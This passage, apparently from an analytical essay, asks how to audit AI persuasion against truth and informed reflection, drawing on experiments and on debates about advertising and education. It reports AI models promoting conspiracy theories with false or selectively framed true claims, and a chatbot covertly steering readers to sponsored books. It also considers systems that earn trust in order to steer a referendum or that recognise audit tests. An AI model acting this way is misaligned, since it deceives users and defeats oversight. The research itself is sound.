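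The ratio can be high because listeners see through false arguments or because the persuader doesn't make them. Imagine a system that convinces 80% of people whichever side it argues, but takes the true side nine times out of ten. Then 90% of the beliefs it produces are true, although the listeners can't tell its good arguments from its bad ones. It would be unwise to rely on listeners to see through a superhuman persuader's false arguments. An auditor would need to know how often the system takes the true side in ordinary use and how convincingly it can argue for a falsehood when ordered to.

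A ratio above 1 does not guarantee that listeners decide any better. The prosecutor's investigation has a ratio of 7 to 3, or about 2.3, because it reports "guilty" for all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. That is just informative enough to make the judge convict. If the judge insisted on being 90% sure, the prosecutor would need a ratio of 21, which means wrongly accusing fewer than one innocent defendant in twenty. The ratio that a guarantee should require therefore depends on how likely a claim was at the outset and how bad it would be to get it wrong. It should be higher for advice on whether to make a constitution permanent than for advice on which film to watch, where a low ratio would do little harm.

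### Whether truth is more persuasive

If people were much harder to convince of false claims than of true ones, a guarantee meant to protect deliberation could rely more on their own judgment. In 2024 Costello and others reported that conversations with an AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether AI could also increase it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-checker rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

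| AI model | Claims rated false when promoting the theory | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when debunking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |
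| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o moved people about as far towards the theories as away from them. Participants in both experiments rated its arguments as stronger, and said they had learned more new information, when it was misleading them than when it was debunking the theories. They may simply have enjoyed hearing that a theory they half believed was right.

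Arguing for the truth did produce large changes of mind more often. With the safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Treating those figures as success rates gives a ratio of about 2.3, close to the prosecutor's. If the AI were equally likely to argue either side, about 70% of the people it moved that far would have moved toward the truth. Costello and colleagues first found this difference by looking through the data afterwards, but it appeared again in their later experiments, including the one with newer models.

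Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote the theories by about two-thirds and did not noticeably weaken its debunking. Some of this reduction came from noncompliance. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the model made little attempt to do so and often argued against the theory instead. When it complied, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect while making few false claims. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief rose by about five points. The model did this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and putting true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between "local" truth, the accuracy of each claim, and "global" truth, the accuracy of the conclusion.

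That is very close to what the adviser does in case 5, and fact-checking individual claims would miss it. Using a model that usually wouldn't argue for the false side did work. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions as the last three models in the table, including permission to invent evidence, but it promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was asked to. It usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5.2 would mislead people as rarely about a commercial product or an election.

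The participants were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion by Claude, Gemini or Grok, it rose by between 4 and 9 points, and none of these increases was clearly more than chance. If people behave this way with real posts, public discussion might filter out some falsehoods that they accept in private, but those falsehoods could still affect how they vote and spend money.

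In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI. The AI followed one of eight sets of instructions, most of them based on a theory of persuasion. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's own moral values worked less well than simply telling the AI to be persuasive, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

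Pressure to produce claims made the claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Training smaller models to choose the most persuasive of several replies also made their claims slightly less accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of about 6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

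Yet the falsehoods did not seem to help. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Mills's account would require someone to pass off a bad reason as a good one, which nobody had to do here, and Klenk's description of carelessness fits much better. These models are from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be able to make as many claims with fewer mistakes, but they would be no less able to argue for whatever their owners choose.

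False claims may matter more for persuading people of conspiracy theories, because fewer accurate claims support them. On most political questions, both sides can make many true claims. A ban on false statements would therefore offer the least protection on the questions people most need to deliberate about.

### The six cases

| Case | What the persuader believes | Whether the message is true | Whether it would change with the facts | What a guarantee needs |
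|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friend's open argument | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Teacher's praise and repetition | Allowed | Little to check | Unclear | Allowed |
| 3. Soft-drink advertisement | Unclear | Nothing to check | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 4. "Lonely" companion chatbot | Unclear | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 5. Adviser who selects true facts | Depends whether it believes the conclusion | Allowed, if the conclusion is true | Forbidden | Forbidden |
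| 6. Far abler tutor | Allowed | Allowed, if the tutor is right | Allowed, if its lessons follow the facts | Disputed |

Sensitivity to the facts is the first standard that lets us distinguish an honest tutor from one that teaches whatever suits its owner, without requiring the pupil to understand the tutor's methods. It also applies to the companion chatbot. An auditor does not need to decide whether a chatbot can be lonely, only to show that it makes the remark whenever a user tries to leave, whatever else has happened that day.

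The teacher's method would work equally well for teaching children to lie. She passes the test only if it considers why she chose the lesson and ignores how she teaches it, and her choice depends more on values than on facts. The advertisement fails because the company would use the same music and attractive people even if the drink tasted bad. A guarantee based on sensitivity would therefore have to apply only to some speakers, such as those people consult for information or advice.

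### Who decides what is true

A rule against false persuasion would need an official judge of truth, who could easily threaten the deliberation the rule was meant to protect. A test of whether persuasion responds to evidence needs such a judge much less often. For example, an auditor could give an AI medical adviser two versions of an invented file that differ only in which of two drugs did better in a trial. If the adviser recommends its owner's drug both times, the auditor learns that the recommendation didn't depend on the trial results, without having to know which drug is actually better.

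Such an audit shows only how a system handles the facts it receives. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor would pass, since he reports every result faithfully and persuades only through his choice of what to investigate. A drug company could likewise choose which trials to fund, or which databases its adviser searches, and let the adviser summarise the results honestly. An auditor would need to examine those choices too, and they may be made by people who have nothing to do with the AI system.

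The auditor could also use real questions whose answers come out later, such as forecasts. Facts that are still emerging are the hardest to audit. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examines theories about events that are still in progress. At that stage, a system that follows the evidence may sound the same as one that repeats the official account, and real events will reveal the difference only if that account proves wrong. Invented files could reveal it earlier, unless the system has learned to recognise them.

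### Questions of value

People also deliberate about what to value, where there may be no fact for an auditor to change. If an AI tries to convince someone that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, nobody can prepare two files that differ only in whether that is true. Gorin writes of reasons instead of truth, which helps in principle, since there can be better and worse reasons for caring about something. But a regulator who ranked those reasons would be making judgments that the public should make for itself.

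Arguments about values usually rest partly on facts, though, which an auditor can check. Most people deciding how to treat fish, for example, care whether fish feel pain. The facts Anna kept from Bob were biological, and her offence on Breakey's account does not depend on who is right about abortion. An auditor could therefore ask an assistant for help thinking about abortion and check whether it volunteers the facts each side finds awkward. This would catch a system that hides those facts, but not one that mentions them all and then presses a single moral view on everyone who asks. Some philosophers would deal with that by asking what a person would endorse after informed reflection, instead of what is true.

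### People who argue one side

A defence lawyer argues for her client whether or not he is guilty, so what she says is a poor guide to the truth. Few people want to forbid this, because the other side has a lawyer too and the jury knows what both are there to do. The outcome of the trial can depend on the facts even if neither lawyer's position does. Breakey's condition about expectations similarly allows for one-sided persuasion by politicians and salespeople, since a listener who knows he is hearing one side can look for the other.

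Costello and colleagues provide some evidence that hearing the other side helps. After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to almost 6 points below its starting level. But the correction came immediately and with an admission by the researchers. The second AI also had definite falsehoods to rebut, which it would not have had if the first AI had said only true things.

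Opposing advocates protect a listener only if they are fairly evenly matched and he hears both. If one party to a dispute can afford a superhuman persuader and the other can't, the result will depend more on who paid than on who was right. It is also often unclear what role a chatbot has. Breakey warns that a persuader may think it obvious that she is arguing for one side when her listener has good reason to think otherwise. A chatbot that helps users with homework and later recommends a sponsor's product puts them in that position. A guarantee could allow one-sided AI in settings where an opponent will answer it, and require any system that people use as an adviser to be sensitive to the facts.

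### Honest advice as preparation

Gorin's liar would do very well in an audit during the two months he spends earning trust. Suppose an assistant gives someone 1,000 pieces of advice over several years. In 999 cases the advice follows the facts, but in the other it tells her to vote the way the assistant's owner wants in a referendum that would permanently fix a constitution. The assistant would still score very well on average. The honest advice would probably also make the dishonest advice more effective, since Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction.

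An auditor who suspects this should score the system on each subject separately instead of relying on its average score. The most important subjects are those where the system's owner has something to gain and the decision would be hard to reverse. To identify them, the auditor must know what the owner wants.

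## Testing influence against what a person would endorse after informed reflection

An auditor who cannot find out what an AI's owner wants could instead ask what the listener would decide if she had the facts and enough time to think. By this test, an AI that leads her away from that decision has manipulated her, whatever method it used and whoever paid for it.

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) develops this idea into a definition. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move the listener's choices further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has seen all the available relevant information and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question is. Information is "available" if humanity as a whole can look it up, for instance on the public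 internet.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that a new tram line will pay for itself, and would put the chance at 60% after informed reflection. A statement that lowers her estimate to 30% is deceptive. One that raises it to 70% is not, because it leaves her 10 points from her considered view instead of 20. One that raises it to 90% is deceptive, even though it moves her in the right direction, because it leaves her 30 points away.

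Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney compares what the listener would have chosen if the speaker had said nothing with what she chooses after listening. The statement is manipulative if it tends to lead her to an option she would regard as worse from the semi-ideal position. He asks what her better-informed self would endorse for her actual self, because the two may need to do different things. For example, a patient may need to look up a drug's side effects before taking it. Her informed counterpart already knows them, but would still advise the patient to look them up.

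### Three demands on a definition

Tarsney wants a definition that could support rules for AI, which he thinks should be stricter than the rules for people. He sets three requirements for it.

The test must cover more than false statements, since true statements can also mislead, as the adviser's do in case 5. In 2021 Evans and others proposed focusing on false statements that an AI should have recognised as false. Users could guard against subtler tricks by asking the AI whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. Tarsney thinks this is useful but insufficient, because people can't question an advertisement, and a capable system might discourage them from asking.

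The definition also must not depend on claims about the AI's mental states. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian is dangerous whether or not it has them. Tarsney therefore looks only at the effect on the listener. His definition also does not require concealment.

Finally, the definition must not permit paternalism. If manipulation meant leading people to act against their real interests, it would not be manipulation for an AI to hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep people rightly confident that vaccines are safe, or to exaggerate how quickly exercise improves health. Someone would have to decide which beliefs are rational and what is good for people to distinguish well-meant deception from malicious deception. Tarsney expects that AI systems would then promote the beliefs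 and values of their developers or regulators.

This is why he wants conditions that real people could be placed in. Philosophers often imagine an ideal adviser who knows everything and reasons perfectly for as long as necessary. Nobody can consult such an adviser, so regulators who claimed to know its advice would in practice be giving their own. In semi-ideal conditions, people see only public information, may misunderstand it or reason badly, and have limited time. An auditor can put people in roughly that position and find out what they conclude.

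Tarsney's definition judges an influence only by where it leads. If most smokers would endorse giving up after informed reflection, a subliminal message that made them give up would not count as manipulative. A system could therefore lead people to the conclusions they would reach by deliberating without letting them deliberate. An auditor could reduce this problem by also asking people in semi-ideal conditions whether they would endorse being influenced in that way, since many smokers might want to stop but still object to a subliminal message.

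### From a definition to an experiment

Tarsney would evaluate a system by comparing people's initial views, their views after exposure to the AI, and the views they endorse in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. One person can't easily supply all three, because she would still remember what the AI told her when she began to reflect. An auditor could instead randomly assign people to talk to the AI, to receive full information and time to reflect, or to do neither.

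Suppose average support for a proposal is 50 out of 100 among people who neither reflected nor talked to the AI, and 60 among those who reflected. If support among those who talked to the AI is 45, the AI has moved people away from their considered view. If it is 58, the AI has moved them closer to it. If it is 75, the AI has moved them past that view, and they are now further from it than when they started.

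Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can cheaply produce many customised versions of each one. He concludes that other AI systems would have to do much of the monitoring. The amount of work matters less for a rare decision that would be hard to reverse. Before a referendum on a permanent constitution, for example, it would be a small effort to spend a few thousand hours finding out what informed voters would endorse.

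### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) ran an experiment similar to this one, but took their reflection groups from earlier deliberative polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and answer the survey again. The four polls used in the experiment took place in the United States from 2019 to 2023. They had 2,460 participants in all and covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, energy, voting and the design of chatbots.

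They then recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They did not tell the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed one of the poll topics, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Everyone rated a set of proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

People who discussed the proposals changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points on general policy and 1.30 points on chatbots, counting changes in either direction. Some of this was probably because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

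Proposals that gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more in the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant for general policy (p = 0.02) and for chatbots (p = 0.01), so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about once in 50 and once in 100 tries, respectively. There was no detectable association among people who had talked about travel. The p-values are good evidence that a link exists, but they don't measure how strong it is. Hewitt and colleagues note that random error in both sets of results probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

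Deliberation in the polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after people talked to an AI, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The researchers suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but did not confirm this.

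An AI can move a group's average opinion in the same direction as informed reflection would, while moving each person further from the view they would reach by reflecting. Suppose ten people all rate a proposal 5 and would all rate it 6 after informed reflection. If an AI moves five of them to 9 and the other five to 3, the average is exactly 6, but each person is now three points from their considered view instead of one.

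The overall association could also hide steering on the one proposal that affected a model's maker. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and regard those that benefit the maker as especially worrying. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same researchers add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and suggest using the comparison alongside tests of accuracy and fairness. The results are also a poor guide to how an AI adviser with something to sell would influence people, since the models in the experiment had no side to promote.

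Kroner Dale and colleagues would treat a missing or negative association with the polls as a warning sign, but they wouldn't treat a perfect one as the goal, and they don't want developers to train systems to match the polls. A system trained that way could learn to push users towards known poll results by whatever means worked, and it would then match the polls better as it became more manipulative.

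### What else to compare with

Tarsney's reflecting group is one possible baseline. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes discusses several others in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*.

In 2024 Max Harms suggested comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising the AI for any difference. He offered this only as a stopgap. The penalty applies to good influence as well as bad, and Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objects that even plain facts can change what a person wants, though he later said he might have overstated the point. A simple version of the rule would also reward an AI for staying silent while somebody else misled its user.

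A more ambitious baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances. This would allow an AI to change people's values as long as it moved them towards that conclusion. Byrnes thinks this baseline is worth considering, but he asks whether such reflection would have a definite result, since someone who reflected forever might go mad. He also wonders how many people would end up with true beliefs. Auditors can't check an AI's influence directly against this baseline, because they can't put anyone through unlimited reflection.

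Asking people afterwards whether they were glad of the influence would be much easier, but Byrnes points out in his essay that a brainwashed person would be very happy to have been brainwashed. Byrnes thinks people should ideally judge an influence in advance. That would expose brainwashing, but people with firm opinions may also refuse in advance to let even a good argument change their minds.

Tarsney's definition has a similar weakness if the reflection begins too late. Someone whose values an AI has already changed may study all the public information for a month and still endorse what the AI steered them toward. The comparison works only if people reflect from the values they had before the AI influenced them, and a lifelong user may never have had such values.

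### Whether reflection has one answer

This test assumes that informed reflection would lead a person to one particular conclusion. Carlsmith (2021) doubts this in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the theory that a person should value whatever an idealised version of that person would value. He finds the theory attractive, but thinks it cannot provide the single authoritative standard that some people want from it.

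Carlsmith worries that a person with full information would be unrecognisable. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons the actual Carlsmith could never follow. He sees no obvious way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Semi-ideal conditions largely avoid the problem because they involve ordinary people who are somewhat better informed.

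Another of Carlsmith's examples does apply to them. An altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If she reads it, she will think it showed her a better way to live, but she now considers it brainwashing. A definition that requires "all relevant information" has to either include the novel or leave it out, and that choice may determine which values she endorses.

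The order in which she reads things and the people she talks to could matter too. She may not be able to settle such questions by choosing the best way to reflect, because she may be just as unsure which way is best. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on the matter using the best procedure. Adding more reflection doesn't clearly help. If ten copies of him thought about a question for a thousand years, he would still wonder why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

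He doesn't conclude that every outcome is equally good. Different ways of reflecting may agree on a lot, and hardly any plausible version of a person would devote her life to eating bricks. An auditor could therefore run several reflection groups with different briefings, reading orders and moderators. If their conclusions fell between 55 and 65, an AI that moved people from 60 to 80 would have taken them outside that range.

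The range would probably be narrow for a question about pension fees and wide for one about what makes a life worth living. Within a wide range, an AI could choose where people ended up without failing the test. Carlsmith believes that at some point people have to create their values by choosing, because reflection has nothing more to discover. If he is right, an AI would have the most freedom under this test to steer the choices that people most need to make for themselves. A guarantee would need another rule for those choices, such as requiring advisers to disclose whom they work for.

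### The six cases

| Case | Approval afterwards | Informed reflection | What a guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Friend's open argument | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Teacher's praise and repetition | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| 3. Soft-drink advertisement | Usually allowed | Depends whether the viewer would endorse buying the drink | Allowed |
| 4. "Lonely" companion chatbot | Unclear | Forbidden, if he would endorse leaving | Forbidden |
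| 5. Adviser who selects true facts | Allowed, if he never finds out | Forbidden, if he would regard the result as worse | Forbidden |
| 6. Far abler tutor | Allowed | Allowed, if the pupil would reach the same view | Disputed |

The do-nothing baseline is missing from the table because it would count against all six whenever they changed what somebody valued.

A small child cannot study the evidence on honesty and reach a considered view of it. We could ask the adult she becomes, who will probably be glad she was taught to be honest, but her approval would come after the teaching, and children raised in a cult often grow up to approve of their upbringing too. Having parents or the public reflect on the child's behalf seems sensible, but then other people are deciding what is good for her.

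Whether the advertisement passes this test depends on the viewer. Someone who likes the drink and can afford it may endorse buying it after reading everything known about sugar, while someone with diabetes may not. Tarsney's definition concerns what a statement tends to do, so a regulator would need to know how most viewers would decide. That may be fair, but it could forbid an advertisement for a sugary drink and allow an otherwise identical one for bottled water.

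The test handles the adviser in case 5 well. An auditor only needs to show that its listeners chose options they would have considered worse if they had seen the rest of the facts, not that the adviser hid or believed anything. But "worse" here means worse than what they would have chosen without the adviser. Suppose a man would have left his savings in a drawer. The adviser hides a much better fund from him and steers him to a mediocre one that pays the adviser's owner a commission. The mediocre fund is still better than the drawer, so on Tarsney's definition the adviser has not manipulated him about where to put his money. An auditor could catch the adviser by also checking the man's beliefs, since he now wrongly thinks the fund is the best available.

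In the tutor example, this test has an advantage over asking whether the pupil understands the tutor's methods, because the pupil can check the tutor's conclusions later with the help of books, other teachers and time. But the test can go wrong when the tutor is better than these other sources. Semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee good reasoning, so a pupil might read everything in the library and still keep his mistake. Under the definition, a tutor who corrected that mistake would be deceiving him. Hewitt and colleagues recognise the same problem with deliberative polls, and say it would be wrong to penalise a model for giving people useful information that the polls lacked.

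A defender could answer that the tutor's explanation is available information, so the reflecting pupil should see it too. The honest tutor would then pass the test, but a superhuman persuader could also put its own arguments into the baseline. If those arguments can mislead people in conversation, they may mislead the reflection group as well.

### Who prepares the reflection

Nobody can read all the information on tax policy, so somebody has to choose what the reflection group sees. That person has the same opportunity as the adviser in case 5, and could shape the standard used to judge everyone else. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who write briefings for deliberative polls cannot be neutral. Letting opposing sides choose some of the material and question each other's experts should help, at least when the sides are well organised. It helps less when an interest has no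 advocate or when nobody has yet thought of the best objection.

Limiting the information to what is public creates another gap. If a drug company withholds its unfavourable trials, an AI's recommendation of the drug will match the reflection group's conclusions. The auditor would need access to unpublished records and would have to decide which of them people ought to see.

AI can also steer the discussion itself. In a society where most people consult AI every day, members of the reflection group will arrive with opinions that AI helped form, and much of what they read will be AI-generated. Hewitt and colleagues found that their six models influenced people in very similar ways. If similar systems had also shaped the reflection group's views, the comparison could show close agreement even when all the systems had misled people.

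Older poll results are less exposed to AI's influence on participants, but they go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration, among other subjects, because the relevant information had changed within a few years. Auditors could regularly commission new polls and keep AI out of the discussions, but they could not remove its earlier influence on the participants. Recruiting people who rarely use AI would reduce that influence, though these people might differ from everyone else in other ways.

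Kroner Dale and colleagues hope to make frequent testing affordable by simulating users and running experiments with humans only when a simulation gives unusual results. This could catch some problems early. But to catch them reliably, simulated users would have to be vulnerable to the same tricks as real ones, including tricks researchers had never seen. A new form of manipulation might not affect the simulated users, and so might never trigger an experiment with humans.

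### Questions that only the AI understands

The comparison fails completely when nobody can reach an informed view without the AI. Suppose a very capable system designs a new kind of constitution and predicts how it would work over several centuries. People who spent a year studying public information might understand too little of the design to endorse or reject it. Their opinion would be informed only if the AI explained the design to them, and then it would no longer be independent of the AI.

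Such questions may be among the most important that people ask AI. Byrnes thinks very capable AI should mainly be used to discover important truths and explain them to people, and he argues that it can't do this well unless it cares whether they understand. It would have to notice where they were confused and look for ways to clear up the confusion. A system whose goal was to get them to accept its constitution could behave in much the same way.

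An auditor could imitate the situation with questions that specialists understand and the public does not. One group of lay people would learn about a question from the AI, and another would spend several weeks learning about it from specialists who disagree with each other. If the two groups reached similar conclusions on many such questions, this would give some reason to trust the AI's explanations elsewhere. It would be a weak reason to trust the proposed constitution, though, because a system could learn to recognise the questions that human specialists can check.

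## Why argument, education and advertising are allowed, and whether AI may be held to more

Much of what people believe and want would look doubtful compared with what they would conclude after several weeks of study with specialists who disagree with each other, but nobody holds them to that standard. Societies let people argue, teach and advertise using methods that some accounts of manipulation condemn, and rely on the surrounding circumstances to limit the harm. If those circumstances prevent most of the harm, the same method could be harmless from one speaker and dangerous from another.

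### One-sided and unwelcome argument

A campaigner who mentions only the facts on her side fails a test of following the truth, but people put up with her because they know what campaigners do. Tarsney points out that we expect lawyers to say they are confident the jury will acquit their client, and politicians to say they are confident of winning, even if they aren't. Listeners discount such remarks easily because they have spent their lives among people who make them.

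A listener who knows that a speaker may have left something out still doesn't know what it is. He also needs to hear from an opponent who is as able as the speaker and has time to answer before anyone decides. A damaging leaflet that arrives the evening before an election seems unfair because the other side has no time to answer it, even if every line in it is true.

Unwelcome argument needs a different defence. Suppose a woman tells her brother over dinner how farmers keep pigs, though he never asked, and he feels guilty. An account of manipulation based on pressure might count this as manipulation. But if people could veto every argument that made them uncomfortable, hardly anyone would hear a criticism of how they live. Her brother can change the subject or leave the table, and his annoyance will probably make her stop fairly soon. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion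 by AI, observes that AI systems lack this restraint. They don't get tired or worry about their reputations as people do, and they can keep talking for as long as the listener will. A right to raise an unwelcome subject does not obviously include a right to raise it every evening for a year.

### Teaching before children can weigh reasons

The teacher in case 2 uses praise and repetition on children who can't yet assess what she tells them. Philosophers of education disagree about what turns such training into indoctrination: the content, the method, the teacher's intention, or the effect on the pupil.

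Defining indoctrination by the teacher's intention works better than defining it by content or method. If indoctrination means teaching disputed doctrines as fact, a chemistry teacher who punishes every question does not indoctrinate anyone as long as she sticks to chemistry. If it means using repetition and reward, then teaching the multiplication table counts, and so does much of the ordinary care of a three-year-old. On the intention account, the indoctrinator wants pupils to keep a belief whatever evidence they meet later, and a teacher of honesty need not want that. But a sincere teacher in a closed sect may think he is simply showing children the truth, and it is unclear what an AI tutor intends.

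On an account based on results, the test is whether the pupil can still question what she learned. This test best suits a guarantee meant to protect deliberation, because questioning is a large part of deliberating. It also explains why people accept training given without reasons. At fifteen, a child who learned honesty through praise can read an argument that lying is sometimes right, and she can weigh it better because she learned to listen and to tell the truth. Her approval of the training would prove little, but it matters that she could come to disapprove. If a school taught a disputed moral code for forty years and no former pupil ever gave up any of it, that would be a reason to examine the school more closely.

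The philosopher Robert Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), distinguishes brainwashing from liberal education by how much the influencer controls. A brainwasher arranges all the conditions necessary for a belief, while a liberal teacher offers information that students take up or not according to their own interests. By this standard, a teacher of small children is uncomfortably close to the brainwasher, since she decides what they hear, practise and are praised for. But her control ends as the children meet other teachers, read other books and grow up to be as capable as she is.

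It is also hard to say how much questioning people must be capable of. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* describes a dispute about this. Sneddon held that real self-rule requires being able to re-examine one's whole idea of a good life. Cunningham objected that this would deny self-rule to followers of almost any creed, such as Catholicism. Aylsworth thinks the objection may be unfair, because people might need only the capacity to re-examine their lives, whether or not they use it. A guarantee could protect that capacity without requiring anyone to doubt their religion.

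### Whether advertisers create the desires they satisfy

Galbraith rejected advertisers' common defence that they only help people get what they want. He thought producers create the wants along with the goods, which he called the dependence effect. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied that people also get their desires for music, art and knowledge from the culture around them. If only untaught desires were really ours, we would want food, shelter, sex and little else.

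Arrington agrees with Hayek and uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's test, under which a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it. Arrington disowns his desire for a steak sauce whose maddening television advertisement made the name stick in his head. But he thinks people accept most of the desires they get from advertising, since they often buy the same products again without regret. He also denies that fanciful promises make a purchase irrational. A woman who buys a lipstick advertised as an "adventure in paradise" may want a feeling of adventure, and may get it.

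Roger Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, replied that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason. In Aylsworth's summary, Crisp holds that many people strongly want not to be manipulated like this, so a desire created by such advertising conflicts with another of their desires. If an advertisement has linked a drink to a viewer's unconscious wish to be young, she cannot weigh that wish as a reason, because she doesn't know it is influencing her. Tom Beauchamp likewise argued that advertising can be manipulative when it influences people by means other than information.

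Arrington and Crisp also disagree about whether advertisers control their customers. Arrington says they do not, because they appeal to desires people already have and do not arrange everything else that a purchase requires. Crisp replies with the example of an evil genius who makes someone dance a jig by working on a desire she already has. He is surely right that this is control, since few manipulators create their victims' desires from nothing. Repeat purchases are also weak evidence that people approve of their desires, since smokers who want to quit often keep buying cigarettes. Lippke, another critic, adds that advertising promotes consumption as a way of life, so it may have shaped the standards by which people approve of their desires.

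Crisp's case still depends on advertisements working in the hidden way he describes. In *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising*, Phillips accepts that such advertisements would probably be unethical by most of the standards he considers, including autonomy and overall benefit, but he denies that real advertisements work as the critics suppose.

Aylsworth suggests asking whether the person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had paid attention to it. A smoker who goes to a hypnotist may be happy for him to use her unconscious fears, so Aylsworth sees no violation. But he thinks most manipulative advertising would fail this test, because people would not accept a company's profit as a good reason for tampering with their desires. The soft-drink advertisement in case 3 probably fails too. Allowing it would require another justification, perhaps that such advertisements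 have little effect.

### How much advertising sells

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods in the United States. Companies tend to advertise where they expect to sell, which makes advertising look more effective than it is. But stations sell most advertising time in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week and place an advertisement runs are partly accidental. The researchers used this accidental variation to isolate the effect of advertising on sales.

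For the median brand, a 1% increase in advertising raised present and future sales by 0.014% in total. At that rate, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and for more than 80% of the brands a typical week's advertising cost more than it earned. Earlier reviews of published studies found much larger effects, perhaps because researchers are more likely to publish successes.

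This supports Phillips on whether advertisements dictate what people buy. It doesn't answer Lippke, because the study measured each brand's advertising separately, and thousands of weak advertisements could together make shopping seem more important than it is. Advertising also may not stay weak. Piety, in *Advertising as Experimentation on Human Subjects*, calls consumers' scepticism a flimsy defence against an industry that keeps testing its tactics in the field and has increasingly detailed data about its targets.

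Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a stronger kind of advertising. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked one in five books as sponsored.

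| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

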